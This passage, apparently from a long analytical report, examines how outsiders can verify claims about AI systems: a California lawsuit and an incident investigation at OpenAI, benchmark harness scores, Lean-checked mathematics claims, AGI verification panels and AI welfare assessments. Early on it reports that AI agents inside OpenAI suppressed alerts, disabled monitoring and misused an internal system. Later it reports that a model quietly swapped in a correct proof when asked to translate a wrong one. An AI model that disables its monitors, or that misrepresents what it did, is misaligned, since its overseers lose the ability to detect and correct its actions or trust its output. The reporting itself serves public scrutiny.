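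The independent report helps OpenAI's defence less than Pusateri implied. It shows that the company shared a good deal of evidence about one incident, but the lawsuit is largely about safeguards and monitoring, which the investigators had agreed not to assess. Some of what they recorded may help the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", while Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable". The outage and the restart in early July are directly relevant to that dispute, because OpenAI resumed the experiments days after learning that agents had misused an internal system.

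The state does not appear to be seeking an independent monitor. NPR reports that the state wants the court to stop the practices and order OpenAI to pay damages. The Associated Press reports that it wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither report mentions a monitor. But a judge who ordered changes would need some way to check that OpenAI had made them, so a monitor could still become part of an injunction or a settlement.

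Cooperation has so far produced more public evidence about the Hugging Face attack than compulsion has. The outside investigators received over a thousand full transcripts within three weeks and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI has much less reason to be open with a prosecutor who may use its answers in court. But OpenAI could choose which questions the investigators examined, and they admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the report. Bonta can ask about every incident, as the European Commission has also done, and can ask a court to enforce his demands.

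Legislators could combine some of these advantages by letting an incident investigator demand records while keeping the investigator's report out of lawsuits for damages. The investigator would also need the power to order a company to preserve evidence. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents do that during an incident, some of the records an investigator would subpoena may never have been created.

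## Claims about what kind of system it is

The investigation at OpenAI established what a group of AI agents had done. Developers and their critics also argue about what a system is: whether it has general intelligence, makes original discoveries or could have feelings. The answers may be of little help in judging how dangerous the system is. A model could solve famous problems in mathematics without threatening anyone, and a less impressive one could do a lot of damage.

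Outside experts can settle a claim about what kind of system an AI is if people already agree on what would prove it. People largely agree on how to score a fixed test and on what counts as a solved problem in mathematics. They agree less on what makes a good research paper, and hardly at all on what would make a machine conscious.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them. In September 2026 it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model.

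Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (or scaffold), which is the same for every company's models. The harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to write in its notes for later. The score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal conditions.

Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. The harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation as it gets longer. The score measures how well Astra plays with the tools its developer designed for it. Astra still scored 96.7% with this harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so its memory made more difference than its reasoning effort.

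Both scores are correct, but many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. But OpenAI had some reason to dislike that harness. In July it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

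ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it called the result a major milestone, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

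### The Erdős problems that were already solved

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI, the list has 1,217 problems, of which 652 remain unsolved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as "open" only because he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

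Bloom didn't need access to GPT-5 to correct the claim, which was about the state of mathematics. He knew what his own list meant, and anyone could look up the papers. Finding a forgotten paper can save a mathematician a good deal of work, but it is a different ability from solving an open problem.

Novelty is harder to judge when a model uses an old idea inside a new result. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a computer-checked version of each argument. One result concerned how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. A mathematician told Scientific American that the proof depended on an argument from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of effectively plagiarising his work. A computer check can't detect this, because it only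 tests whether an argument is valid.

### What a computer check proves

The computer checks use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a statement and its proof as code, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If the whole file compiles, the statement is true.

OpenAI relied on Lean for its biggest claim. On 8 September 2026, it said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had solved one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, and reaches infinite speed in finite time while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first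 ones started, and Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI did not intend to claim the prize.

The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians soon broadly agreed that the result was correct. They had much more trouble with the 166-page paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper.

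In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the code and the paper do not contain the same proof. They explain how this can happen with a school-level example. Take

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a wrong proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression equals −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra quietly used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned code that compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof that Astra was supposed to translate is still wrong.

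Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper bounds certain derivatives (rates of change) of a solution by assuming control of four extra derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code assumes control of five extra derivatives, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different infinite series. For another estimate, the code's bound and argument both differ from the paper's.

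They say the Lean check gives no assurance that OpenAI's paper is right, but they do not say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but specialists still have to check the paper line by line, as they would any other.

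Studying the proof cannot settle the dispute over credit. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two were working on related equations with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster told NPR that he believed OpenAI knew much more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. It offered to show them its prompts, but to settle the dispute an outsider would also need the training data and records of what the agents read.

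### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, and the company also revised 14 others.

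Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is not a reliable estimate of the true error rate, because specialists had had only about a day to read the manuscripts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about those without a Lean check. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and says some of the unchecked results may be flawed.

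The collection also provides little evidence of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem the model failed to solve, and whether it had falsely claimed to solve any.

Some mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or contradict what experts believed. Generating such questions would be a more surprising ability than answering questions from people, and the prompts would help show whether the model has it. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI set up in September, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of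 math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed estimates of the computing but not the prompts or the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The advisory group has not endorsed the results.

### Is it the problem that everyone meant?

Lean checks the statement in the file, so people still have to confirm that it is the one everyone cares about. OpenAI's next big claim led to a dispute on this point.

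On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trust the theory because its predictions are so accurate, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically sound. Doing so is the first half of another of the Clay Institute's problems. The company kept its 1,147-page proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

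Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model had not solved half of the prize problem. The official description "specifically exclude[s]" the weak kind of existence proof that he thinks OpenAI produced, unless it comes with further results about the theory. If Woit has described the proof correctly, the official text supports him. Edward Witten, who helped write that text, called the proof a "very important milestone", but it could be one without meeting the terms of the prize.

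The five physicists released the full manuscript later in November, saying they had felt responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it. Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so keeping the proof secret for a month had only prevented other people from challenging it. His point is a good one, because the five people the company chose could confirm that the code matched a statement, but an outsider had to raise the public question of whether it was the right statement.

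On 20 November Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, said that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the code stated the hypothesis correctly. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, in the same newspaper, said that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof.

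| Claim | Has Lean checked it? | Does the code state the right problem? | The written argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Yes | Hansen thinks so | Hard to read, and differs from the code |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | About 42% of the main results | Each result needs its own check | Uneven; three withdrawn and 14 revised |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, October) | Yes | Five physicists say yes; Woit says it isn't what the prize asks for | The physicists do not claim to understand it fully |
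| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Alpöge has published code | Reports conflict | Alpöge does not yet fully understand it |

### Where experts have to use their judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Because no software can decide whether a research paper is worth publishing, the researchers had the papers' original authors, who were well placed to judge, assess the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

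The original authors knew the questions better than almost anyone, and would notice a weak experiment that looked convincing to others. They had also reached their own answers, which may have made them judge a different approach more harshly. The study covered only two cases, so it is better evidence of what was wrong with these papers than of how often agents fail. A larger study could mix the agents' papers with human ones without telling the reviewers which were which.

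Experts may also agree about a result and disagree about who achieved it. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Laboratory work can show whether the enzymes behave as described, but not what Claude added. To establish that, a reviewer would need the full record of what the scientists told Claude and when Claude proposed each idea. Even with the record, biologists could reasonably disagree about whether spotting a pattern in someone else's data counts as a discovery.

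### A panel to verify general intelligence

General intelligence has several competing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas ARC Prize defines it by how efficiently a system learns. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence of general intelligence under ARC Prize's definition, but much weaker evidence under OpenAI's, because very few jobs consist of puzzles with fixed rules.

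The choice of definition once had large financial consequences. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for a share of its revenue and rights to its technology, and some of these were to end when OpenAI reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The revenue sharing would last until the panel did so, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

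The clause appears to have lost its purpose since then. The companies revised their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so a verdict on AGI would no longer end them early. The companies have not published the whole contract, which may still formally provide for the panel.

Such a panel could have decided whether a system met a definition of AGI that both companies had fixed in advance. That would have settled the contractual question but not the scientific argument over what AGI is, because experts who define it differently can reach different verdicts from the same test results. The panel's members could also have published the evidence and any dissent, so that people who preferred another definition could reach their own conclusion.

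### Could a model have welfare?

No contract even specifies what would count as consciousness. If a model can suffer, how people treat it matters morally, whether or not it is dangerous. Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the welfare and moral status of AI systems, has examined this question for Anthropic. Its first assessment of a Claude model was in 2025, when it assessed Claude Opus 4 before the model's release.

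Eleos mainly interviewed Opus 4, asking about consciousness, experiences, preferences and how it regarded its own deployment. By default, Opus 4 said it was uncertain whether it was conscious, though it often used the language of experience in passing. It was also highly suggestible, and its answers about its own nature changed with the interviewer's framing. Eleos reached no conclusion about whether Opus 4 was conscious and warned against taking its statements at face value.

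In *Why model self-reports are insufficient* (2025), Eleos explains why such statements are weak evidence. Nobody has strong evidence that models have feelings to report. Even if models do have feelings, they may have no way of observing them. And even if a model can observe some of its internal states, what it says may not be based on them. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing in which people describe their feelings, and developers then train them in how to talk about themselves. A model would therefore probably write fluently about an inner life whether or not it had one. For the same reason, a model's denial that it has feelings is no better evidence than a claim that it does.

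Researchers can test some claims about what kind of system a model is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model as it worked, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey knew which concept had been inserted, so the model's report could be checked. The experiment suggests that models have some unreliable ability to observe their own states, but a system could have that ability without feeling anything.

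Some researchers think it is better to judge whether a system is conscious by how it works than by what it says. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. One theory holds that consciousness arises when information enters a limited-capacity shared workspace and becomes available to the rest of the system, so an assessor would look for one in the model's design. The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate it is. They found no strong candidate among the systems of 2023, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

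This method avoids the problem with self-reports, because a model can't acquire a workspace by imitating people who talk about their feelings. But it depends on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and thinks consciousness probably depends on properties of living things. If he is right, a system could have all 14 indicators and feel nothing. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues for agnosticism, because the theories rest on evidence from humans and other animals and he thinks nobody can justifiably extend them to something as different as an AI system.

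Supporters of the indicators can accept much of this, because they treat the indicators as reasons to raise or lower a probability. Someone who gives the underlying assumption a 50% chance should still care whether a model meets two indicators or twelve. McClelland's objection is harder to answer, because McClelland denies that anyone can sensibly choose such a probability. Experts who disagree on these questions can still agree on facts about a particular system, such as whether it has a workspace or whether its reports match its internal states.

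To establish what kind of system a model is, outside experts would need to know how it is built. They can't learn that from interviews, and Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture even from METR.
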